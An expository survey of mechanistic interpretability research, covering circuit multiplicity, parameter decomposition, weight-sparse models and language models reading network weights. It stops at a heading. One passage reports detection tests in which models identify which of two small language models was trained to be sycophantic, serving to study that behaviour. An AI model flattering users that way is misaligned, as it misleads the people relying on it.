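We can also ask whether networks with the same function must have similar forms. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the position of a pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network at every position produces the image. A researcher can also display the activation of any neuron inside the network at every position as a picture.

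The first network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, chose the ones they liked, and received mutated versions of them. Over many generations, visitors produced a skull, a butterfly and an apple without setting out to make them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote each network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the image.

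The two networks output skulls that look identical, but their neurons produce different pictures. The evolved network has only 24 distinct patterns, while the trained network has many more, including fine ripples that don't resemble any part of a skull. Left–right symmetry appears in the early layers of the evolved network and persists, whereas the trained network's pictures become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers.

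Changing a single weight had different effects in the two kinds of network. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another produced a wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the image or altered several things at once, such as the size of the apple and its stem. Kumar and colleagues picked the printed examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but they also published the full set.

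An exact symmetry, in which the trained network has the same orderly structure as the evolved one but written along different axes, is an unlikely explanation for their difference in form. Redrawing each layer's activity along its main directions of variation made the trained network's pictures slightly tidier, but they were still far less orderly than the evolved network's. Changing weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any set of axes, again changed the evolved skull in meaningful ways and distorted the trained one. Networks trained with only ReLU neurons also gave similarly disordered pictures.

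Kumar and colleagues call the disordered structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, separately in several places, and entangled because unrelated ideas affect each other. They suggest that large language models have the same problem. For example, GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this error, but nobody can tell from its answers alone whether it had learned one general method of counting or covered more cases.

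The skulls are convincing evidence that networks with very different forms can produce the same output. The claim about language models is more speculative. Each small network learned a single image, and the training loss depended only on the final colours, so training did not favour a tidy internal structure. A model that had to draw thousands of symmetric faces might do better with a single representation of symmetry. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but haven't tested it.

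### One network, thousands of explanations

Even for a fixed network, there may be several accounts of what its parts do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such accounts for a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network can compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

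They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can compute XOR alone. They tested every possible part by deleting everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to describe every neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations. The average circuit had about 536 such descriptions, for a total of more than 45,000.

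More than one description can fit a neuron's activations perfectly. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so it outputs 0, 1 or 2. If we call any output above 0.5 "on", the neuron computes "or". If we call only outputs above 1.5 "on", it computes "and".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out their intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the chosen neurons' activity with their activity on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This test is demanding because the neurons must have the right effect, but 159 matches passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

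As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit description.

Some of this variety comes from the method. A reader who could say "this neuron adds its inputs" wouldn't have to choose between "and" and "or". The task also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so it rules out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to about four.

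They found 3,209 perfect circuits in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. But they had to restrict the search to its last few layers, which were only three neurons wide, so this is limited evidence about large models. The XOR result is enough to show that more than one explanation can pass the same strict test.

### A warning from a computer chip

Neuroscientists had already seen how misleading such tests can be on a system that people fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502 chip. They knew the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

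"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated processor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only some of the games. A few of these did simple jobs, such as helping to add binary numbers, that Donkey Kong happened to need at that point and the other games didn't, though by the usual reasoning they would count as "Donkey Kong transistors".

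Recording the transistors' activity was just as misleading. Some switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they showed as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness.

An earlier analysis had sorted some of the transistors by their wiring, which worked better. One of its groups contained transistors that store information between steps, and others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse. All the transistors are physically the same, so these differences came entirely from how they were connected. Form did predict function here, but someone who knows that a transistor is part of an inverter still doesn't know that the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

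Jonas and Kording blame part of the failure on the choice of behaviour, because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, removing transistors might have revealed much more. Neural networks differ from chips, but the same problem arises when a researcher ablates a head and measures the loss on ordinary text, which depends on many abilities.

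### How well do the replies work?

One reply is that separately trained networks often develop the same structures, which would be surprising if those structures were arbitrary. He and colleagues list this convergence among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. There is some evidence for it, since the useful weights in the toy interference networks agreed across random starts, and most heads in the retrained two-layer transformers fell into the right LLC group.

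This is a good answer to the worry that a class of component is an accident of one training run. It doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues, who compared two very different ways of making a network, because networks trained in the same way could all share the same kind of disorder. It also doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, because a perfect copy of their XOR network would have the same 85 circuits and the same thousands of descriptions.

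Stricter causal criteria are a better answer to the problem of too many explanations than simplicity is. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation wasn't enough to single one out. Suppose a network contains two separate parts that each compute XOR. Under the test they used for circuits, either part counts as a complete explanation, because it works when the rest of the network is removed. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Neither part would then pass alone, and a correct explanation would have to mention both. But they haven't measured how many explanations would meet this requirement.

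There may also be fewer mechanisms than circuits. In the Pythia models that copy sequences, for example, different searches found different connections, but each search seems to have found part of the same mechanism.

Causal tests can also answer the microprocessor objection if researchers predict a specific change in behavior, not just damage. Removing a "Donkey Kong transistor" shows only that the game won't start without it. But when researchers removed the attention heads behind off-by-one addition, the model went back to giving the ordinary sum.

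A less strict reply is that we don't need a single explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may be reasonable when an explanation only has to predict or control what a network does. The reply is weaker for anyone who wants to edit or retrain the network. The two skull networks produce the same image, so a description of either one's output would fit the other, but changing one weight may make the first skull wink and the second lose its shape.

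## Can the weights be rewritten in parts that people can read?

Researchers usually sort neurons and attention heads because those are the parts a network's architecture provides, but many of these parts do several jobs. Researchers have tried to get better units in two ways, by splitting a trained network's weights into new parts and by training networks with so few connections that people can read the ordinary parts. Both have produced parts that people can describe, mostly in small models. But researchers can easily find a small, readable set of parts that gives the right output and isn't what the model uses.

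### Parts that add up to the original weights

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler sets of weights, few of which matter on any one input. Suppose a layer has the matrix [[3, 1], [1, 3]], and the only inputs it receives are multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). We can write

[[3, 1], [1, 3]] = [[2, 2], [2, 2]] + [[1, −1], [−1, 1]].

On the input (1, 1), the whole matrix and the part [[2, 2], [2, 2]] both output (4, 4), while the part [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] outputs zeros. On (1, −1), the first part outputs zeros and the second gives the same output as the whole matrix, so each of these inputs needs only one part. Splitting the matrix into its two rows would also give parts that add up to it, but then each of these inputs would need both parts.

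The two parts in this example are rank-one matrices, which means that each reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. In a real network nobody knows the right parts beforehand, so a program searches for parts that meet four conditions:

1. They add up to the original weights. An extra part holds any remainder.
2. As few of them as possible matter on any one input.
3. Removing the ones that don't matter, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
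4. Each is simple. Otherwise the whole network could count as one part.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition. It used gradients to estimate how much each part affected the output, then trained the parts so that those with the largest estimates could reproduce the output alone. Such estimates can be badly wrong. For example, if a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a slight change has almost no effect, but removing what causes the attention might have a large effect. Each part was also a complete set of weights, so a thousand parts took as much memory as a thousand networks.

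Stochastic parameter decomposition, which followed in June 2025, saves memory by using rank-one pieces of single matrices. It also trains a second network to predict how important each piece is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). During training, the method multiplies every piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the output. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, in which players try to pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it.

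The main evidence for these two methods came from toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. The methods recovered those mechanisms even when they were in superposition or spread over several neurons or layers. This is a good test, but nobody has a known set of mechanisms to check the results against in a language model.

### What the adversarial ablations add

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), removes random amounts of the unimportant pieces and also uses an optimiser to find the combination of removals that changes the output most.

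This matters because errors can cancel. Suppose 100 pieces each raise a token's score by 0.1 and another 100 each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 200 leaves the score the same, so we might conclude that none of them matters. Removing a random fraction of each piece typically changes the score by about 0.4. Removing only the 100 that raise it changes the score by 10, and an optimiser would soon find that combination.

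The model has 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into as many as 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 of them ever mattered, and only 205 mattered at a typical token position. To see how much of the model these pieces capture, they measured the loss with different sets of pieces in place and checked how far through its original training the model had first reached the same loss.

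| Weights in use | Loss | Point in the original training with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes the last 88% of training, so the pieces that supposedly matter leave out much of what the model learned.

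The gap is bigger in the adversarial test. When the optimiser had 20 steps to find a damaging combination of removals, the model's predictions moved by 0.83 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much predictions differ. With 320 steps, they moved by 40 nats, which ruined them. Some pieces labelled unimportant evidently matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every such attack, because an optimiser can also exploit interference among pieces that the model isn't using. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

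Other tests were more encouraging. In one, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a piece mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Once they ignored importance values below 0.1, the pieces did about as well as transcoder features. In another, they raised the number of available pieces eightfold, and the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders with more available features split them into narrower ones. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't produce extra pieces just because more are available.

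VPD also nearly passes the invariance test. If we change the axes inside a head, we can change its pieces in the same way, and removing them will have the same effect as before. Only a small penalty on the size of the remainder depends on how the weights are written.

### Attention spread over several heads

VPD treats the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same for the keys, values and outputs. A single piece can therefore span several heads, and most pieces do.

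For example, one head in layer 1 (the second layer) gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so by the usual score it is a previous-token head. Several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. VPD found one query piece and one key piece that matter at nearly every position and interact in several heads at once, most strongly over short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces hardly changed it. The previous-token head is therefore only the most visible part of a computation that several heads share.

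The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, with some heads covering short distances and one covering much longer ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from the strength of the interaction and the attention patterns rather than from ablation.

A third mechanism detects phrases such as "there is" and "it seems". It connects a query piece for verbs like "is" to key pieces for "it" and "there", mostly in one head and partly in another. It sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

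Bushnaq and colleagues first suspected that these computations span several heads because the pieces have sizeable weights in each head. They call this weak evidence, and it also fails the invariance test, since some changes of axes inside a head alter the sizes of those weights. These changes don't alter the interaction between a query piece and a key piece.

VPD may be limited by its reliance on finding inputs where the model can do without a piece. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the method would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position.

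### Six pieces or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues next looked for the pieces behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that could produce "her" with everything else removed, and found six. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and others respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

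The explanation is easy to read, but it leaves out most of the computation. When an optimiser could put back any combination of the missing pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the model that favour other words. A search that included this adversarial test kept 150 pieces, and the optimiser could still lower the probability to 0.443. The researchers describe the main routes through those 150 pieces but don't claim to understand them all.

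Removing pieces from the full model gives more direct evidence about what they do. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces that favour this bracket lowered the probability to 0.046, and much of the difference went to other closing symbols, such as ")". The model still tended to predict a closing symbol but no longer favoured the right one, as one would expect from the labels on the two pieces.

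### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece has a single job, changing it should change only that job. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that matters at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one for the token "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Such an edit is difficult because a colon has many other uses that it shouldn't affect.

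They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix, measuring how often each method produced the "o" and how much it disturbed other predictions. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. Manual editing may still be useful when examples are scarce. They acknowledge that they chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them.

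### Splitting matrices without a long training run

VPD has to train both the pieces and the network that predicts their importance. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses far less data. It approximates a weight matrix *W* as a product *AB* of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between *A* and *B* reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates.

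They replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters and compared methods whose replacements predicted text equally well. On tasks such as choosing the right name or pronoun, their circuits needed fewer connections than those built from transcoders or a variant of VPD. The original VPD didn't reproduce the models accurately enough to be included in the comparison. Their method also used less than 1% as much data as the others.

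Yan and colleagues kept a chosen set of units and fixed the rest at their averages, then did the reverse, to show that the units matter. This doesn't test other combinations of removals, and the six-piece account of "her" failed on such combinations. The number of connections also fails the invariance test, because rotating the residual stream can turn a vector of mostly zeros into one with no zeros. The method may still be useful if training leaves some meaning in the stream's original axes.

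### Training a network to be readable

Another option is to make the network simple from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small OpenAI models, trained on Python code, in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

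This training also gives meaning to the stream's coordinates, which are arbitrary in ordinary models. Each neuron can read only a few of them, so training favors coordinates that each have a clear function.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else fixed at its average. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

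One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads or writes a coordinate of the stream) and nine edges, each of which is a nonzero weight. It works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
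2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

Removing the circuits from the models badly damaged performance on the tasks. But the best evidence comes from a different circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of mistake from this design. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model writes only one closing bracket. Both mistakes occurred, and the long lists caused errors in the complete model as well as the extracted circuit.

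Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its circuits. However, the researchers haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

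They have therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. These results are preliminary. They cover only a few signals, and the researchers did not test whether the two models share whole circuits.

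### Small circuits that the model does not use

A circuit, like a transcoder, can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. Researchers call such a circuit unfaithful. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of this problem.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and searched for circuits in nearly the same way as Gao and colleagues. The circuits again looked readable, and in two of three tasks they were smaller than those in an ordinary model. But Drori found four signs that the model did not use these circuits.

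- **Nonsense tasks.** The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that continued a sentence with "when" if it mentioned a girl and "is" if it mentioned a boy, with over 95% accuracy. The model had no reason to have learned this rule. A sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.
- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the extracted circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly and still works, because the remaining value channels respond almost only to names.
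- **Changed roles.** One node in a circuit distinguishes questions from statements. In the original model, the same node's activity doesn't show whether a sentence is a question.
- **Different behaviour on new inputs.** In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should continue with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits just picked the opposite gender to the second name, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of those sentences.

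Drori concludes that the problem comes from the search rather than from sparse training. The search looks for the smallest circuit that does the task, and that circuit may use the model's parts differently from the full model. Normalisation can contribute to this, because removing most of a model shortens the stream vector and the final normalisation layer then magnifies whatever is left. Preventing this magnification made the circuits much larger, and their behaviour on new inputs improved in one model and worsened in another.

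Drori's choice of ablation may have made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues fixed the removed nodes at their averages, whereas Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori says averages might have been more faithful, although even the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. So the experiments don't show that the quotation mark circuit is wrong. The bracket circuit has better support than either of the other circuits, because it predicted mistakes that the full model then made.

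One reply to Drori's post compares the search to looking through scrap metal until you find a piece that works as a screw, which wouldn't prove that a real screw's shape is unrelated to its purpose. This is a fair defence of reading structure, but it doesn't help tell a real screw from a piece of scrap. Another reply describes the same problem with circuits built from parameter decomposition and suggests letting an optimiser decide which discarded nodes to put back, which is the test that the six-piece explanation of "her" failed.

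### Testing weights one at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights and left the rest of the model in place, which avoided the search for circuits. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For one weight in a sparse model, the rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

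To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage to the loss, while restoring it only where the rule did not apply could undo at most 25%. A rule also couldn't cover more than half of all tokens, which excluded descriptions that were true of nearly everything.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. In the last column, passing requires a good average score across ten new samples of text.

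| Model | Same text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Almost none of the rules for the ordinary model held up, although the first column alone would suggest that one in eight of its weights is readable. In the sparse models, many rules held up, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights more meaningful, and it doesn't depend on the method Drori criticised.

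The percentages are less certain. They changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules refer only to a few neighbouring tokens, so they would miss a weight that responds to meaning. They also describe only when a weight matters and leave out what it computes.

### Layers without an activation function

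The nonlinear function in an MLP layer makes it hard to work out from the weights how the inputs combine. A bilinear layer has no such function. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, (*w*·*x*)(*v*·*x*), so its output depends only on products of pairs of inputs. With *w* = (1, 1) and *v* = (1, −1), for example, the neuron computes *x*<sub>1</sub>² − *x*<sub>2</sub>², which corresponds to the matrix [[1, 0], [0, −1]]. Adding up the neurons' matrices, weighted by their output weights, gives one symmetric matrix for each output of the layer. Reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves this matrix unchanged, because the layer's function determines it. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, split such matrices into eigenvectors and found that a few often accounted for most of an output. To check that these eigenvectors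 mattered, they used them to design, from the weights alone, changes to images that fooled a classifier. They also used the method to find circuits in small language models, and report that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones. But the method requires a model with bilinear layers, and stacking several of them makes the interactions much harder to write out.

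## Can a language model read weights that people cannot?

Language models can recover structure from raw weights, but so far mostly structure that people could also find with known methods. Given a small network's weights, the best models can identify which inputs the network responds to, which attention heads copy, and whether the network has been trained. They are less reliable at working out what a trained network does, and often rely instead on memorized facts about well-known games and datasets.

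In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on weight-space programming, which means having such a model read, write or edit another network's weights without gradient descent. The table shows the reading tests from their 2 November post.

| What Astra had to find | Networks | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
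| The game a network plays | Four, with about 17,000 weights each | Weights as text, no tools | 4 of 4 |
| The shape an image generator draws | Three, with 23,824 weights each | Weights as text, no tools | 3 of 3 |
| The language of the training text | Middle layers of three character-level models, 7.2 million weights each | Python | 6 of 6 attempts |
| The copying heads | The same three | Python | Exact in all three |
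| Which of two language models is sycophantic (trained to agree with the user) | Pairs of 270-million-parameter models | Python, weights only | 0 of 4 attempts |
| The same | The same | Python and attention patterns on texts that Astra wrote | 3 of 3 pairs |

In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) argues that tests with code should be considered separately from tests without it. A language model with Python can multiply matrices and compute eigenvalues as a researcher would, while one without it has to find a pattern in thousands of printed numbers.

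Some of these results are weaker than they look. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that guessing between two models three times would give three right answers one time in eight. Astra's confidence in its answers about language was only 0.48 to 0.62.

### How much does the input layer give away?

Each game network's input is a 10 × 10 grid with five channels, and the prompt gave each channel's role, such as "agent" or "obstacles". Each of the 500 input values connects to 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer.

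Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that reading that layer takes little work. Three lines of Python compute the length of each input's vector of 32 outgoing weights, and the matching grid cell is coloured by the result. In the resulting images, the agent's channel in the Breakout network shows a strip along the bottom row, where the paddle moves, and the Pac-Man network shows the maze.

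The maps work because an input that is never active during training gets no updates and keeps its small starting weights, so each map is close to a record of where a kind of object appeared. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the map, though rescaling ReLU neurons could.

Takehi and colleagues claim more broadly that language models read and write weights "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". They point out that Astra could name games without tools, repair a failing network and write new ones from scratch. For naming games, the heatmaps are strong evidence against this claim, because a conventional algorithm does most of the processing needed to identify them. Goedecke grants that doing this arithmetic without running code is beyond people, but calls it superhuman mental arithmetic rather than superhuman research.

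Goworek and colleagues tested how far Astra can read beyond the map. In their replication, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both named the original games 12 times out of 12, and both did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. The researchers then trained networks on three new games with the same grid and channels, and asked Astra about each one three times.

- **Whac-A-Mole.** Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. But it thought the agent hits a mole by stepping on it, when the agent actually has to choose the "do nothing" action.
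- **A falling asteroid that dodges a spaceship's bullets.** Astra correctly described moving down past hazards towards a target on the bottom row. It never noticed that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger each time.
- **A shooter fixed to the middle row.** In one run, Astra reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the agent, and guessed that they fire shots. In the other two, it took the targets for things to catch.

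An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, used only six of the nine holes. Astra found exactly those six, so it must have been reading that network's weights rather than recalling the game. It recovered the layout, which a heatmap also shows, but mostly missed the rules, which determine what the network's actions do.

### Reading without a map

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) uses networks whose input has no spatial layout. They play Atari games from the console's memory, a list of 128 bytes, and all have the same inputs and the same 18 actions. Without tools or a list of candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man.

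Claude usually started by looking for the bytes with the largest outgoing weights. In the Breakout network, these included bytes 99 and 101, which hold the ball's position. Claude found them by reading the weights, but it knew what they stood for from memory, since programmers have published maps of what each byte means. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude again found the bytes that stood out, but it didn't remember a map that fit them.

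A language model may also guess a network's task from its shape. Kundu trained networks on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and added unused inputs and outputs so that all four had the same shape. That shape happened to match that of one task, LunarLander, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. With a different shape, Claude was right in only 6 of 20 main attempts, and its most common answer was another benchmark with that shape.

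Claude did much better when it noticed the unused inputs. In the second version, it was right in all 7 responses that mentioned them and wrong in all 21 that didn't. In one correct response, it reasoned that an unused input would still have its starting weights, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and named a task with six inputs.

Kundu also included ten untrained networks, and Claude recognised all of them. Recognising an untrained network is much easier than understanding a trained one. PyTorch, the software that created many of the ten, starts each weight between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n* by default, where *n* is the number of inputs to the neuron. Weights that stay inside those limits are a strong sign that a network is untrained.

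As a further control, Kundu reordered the hidden neurons of the Atari networks, which doesn't change what the networks compute. Claude was right in 6 of 8 attempts. Kundu acknowledges that this adds little, because reordering leaves every input's row and every output's column in place, and Claude's correct answers relied on those.

### Right groups, wrong names

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) separated reading from remembering more directly. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, without tools or class names.

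CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes. In its standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence for one network and 92% for another. It correctly pointed out that several neurons in the last hidden layer had weights of one sign to the vehicle outputs and the opposite sign to the animal outputs.

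Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was just as accurate, and Claude still grouped those four outputs together. But Claude got every pair of classes that it interpreted wrong, because it relied on the standard order. Output 2, for example, is normally "bird" but now meant "airplane".

In another test, Ahmed shuffled the numbers within each array, which reduced the network's accuracy to 7.8%. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence, whereas it had scored at chance on the shuffled game networks. This is probably because the game networks all share one shape, while 32 × 32 colour inputs and ten outputs suggest CIFAR-10 regardless of the weights.

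Less familiar data caused similar errors. Claude mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos. It gave the name "frog" to the output favoured by a feature that responds most strongly to trees.

Claude was good at calculations that involved only one part of the network. For example, it used the running averages stored in one network's normalisation layers to work out that training had stopped after about three steps. By default, PyTorch moves these averages a tenth of the way towards each new batch's value, so about 73% (0.9³) of the starting value remains after three steps.

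Ahmed found no sign that Claude traced signals from the input to the output. In its responses, Claude described reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling those in between. Most of these tests were single runs of one model, and the original question encouraged Claude to name a well-known dataset. Even so, the result with reordered labels is hard to reconcile with Claude having worked out the classes from the weights, since someone who had done so would have moved the names along with the outputs.

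### Finding copying heads with code

The best evidence that language models can read trained weights comes from the search for copying heads. Takehi and colleagues removed the layers that connect a model to its characters, so Astra couldn't run it on text or multiply its heads out to a vocabulary. In all three models, Astra still listed exactly the heads that copied.

Kundu repeated this with models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. To get an answer key, Kundu ran the complete models and measured each head's induction score. Each model had one head above the cutoff, and Claude named it in 15 of 15 runs. For the Japanese model, Claude named only that head every time. For the other two, it also named heads with much lower scores.

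Claude had Python but could not run the network. It computed the heads' QK and OV matrices, checked their eigenvalues, and compared composition scores with those of random matrices. The prompt did not suggest this method, and Takehi and colleagues report that they never mentioned it to Astra either. But Elhage and colleagues had published the method in 2021, so Maier thinks it fits poorly with the claim that these abilities exceed what we would expect from people.

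Claude also made a mistake by relying on known theory. It assumed that previous-token heads must be in the first layer, so it never found the strongest one in the Python model, which was in the third.

On the question about language, by contrast, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was right only for the English model. Astra had been right in all six attempts on the original models, so the middle layers may contain some evidence of the language. Kundu's result shows that such a test needs several languages and repeated runs, because Claude would have scored 100% on the English model alone.

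Claude did better than Astra at finding the sycophantic model. Using the weights alone, with the token embeddings and vocabulary provided, it chose correctly in all six attempts on three pairs. The failure in the original experiment therefore doesn't reflect a general limit, though three pairs is a small sample.

### Did Astra diagnose a fault from the weights?

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and the model's score on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit raised the score by making the model less likely to repeat itself until it ran out of space, without adding new mathematical ability. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

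The diagnosis was right, but it did not come from the weights alone. Astra also ran the model on looping and non-looping texts and compared the activations (Barry, 2026, *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*). Barry took the direction Astra had found this way, used an ordinary optimisation program to choose the weights, and got the same improvement with one-eighth as many changes.

In Kundu's replication, Claude also stopped much of the looping, raising the score from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. It edited the output layer instead of the internal layers that Astra changed. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the editor has identified the symptom, but it doesn't show that the fault lies in the edited weights.

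### Training a model to read weights

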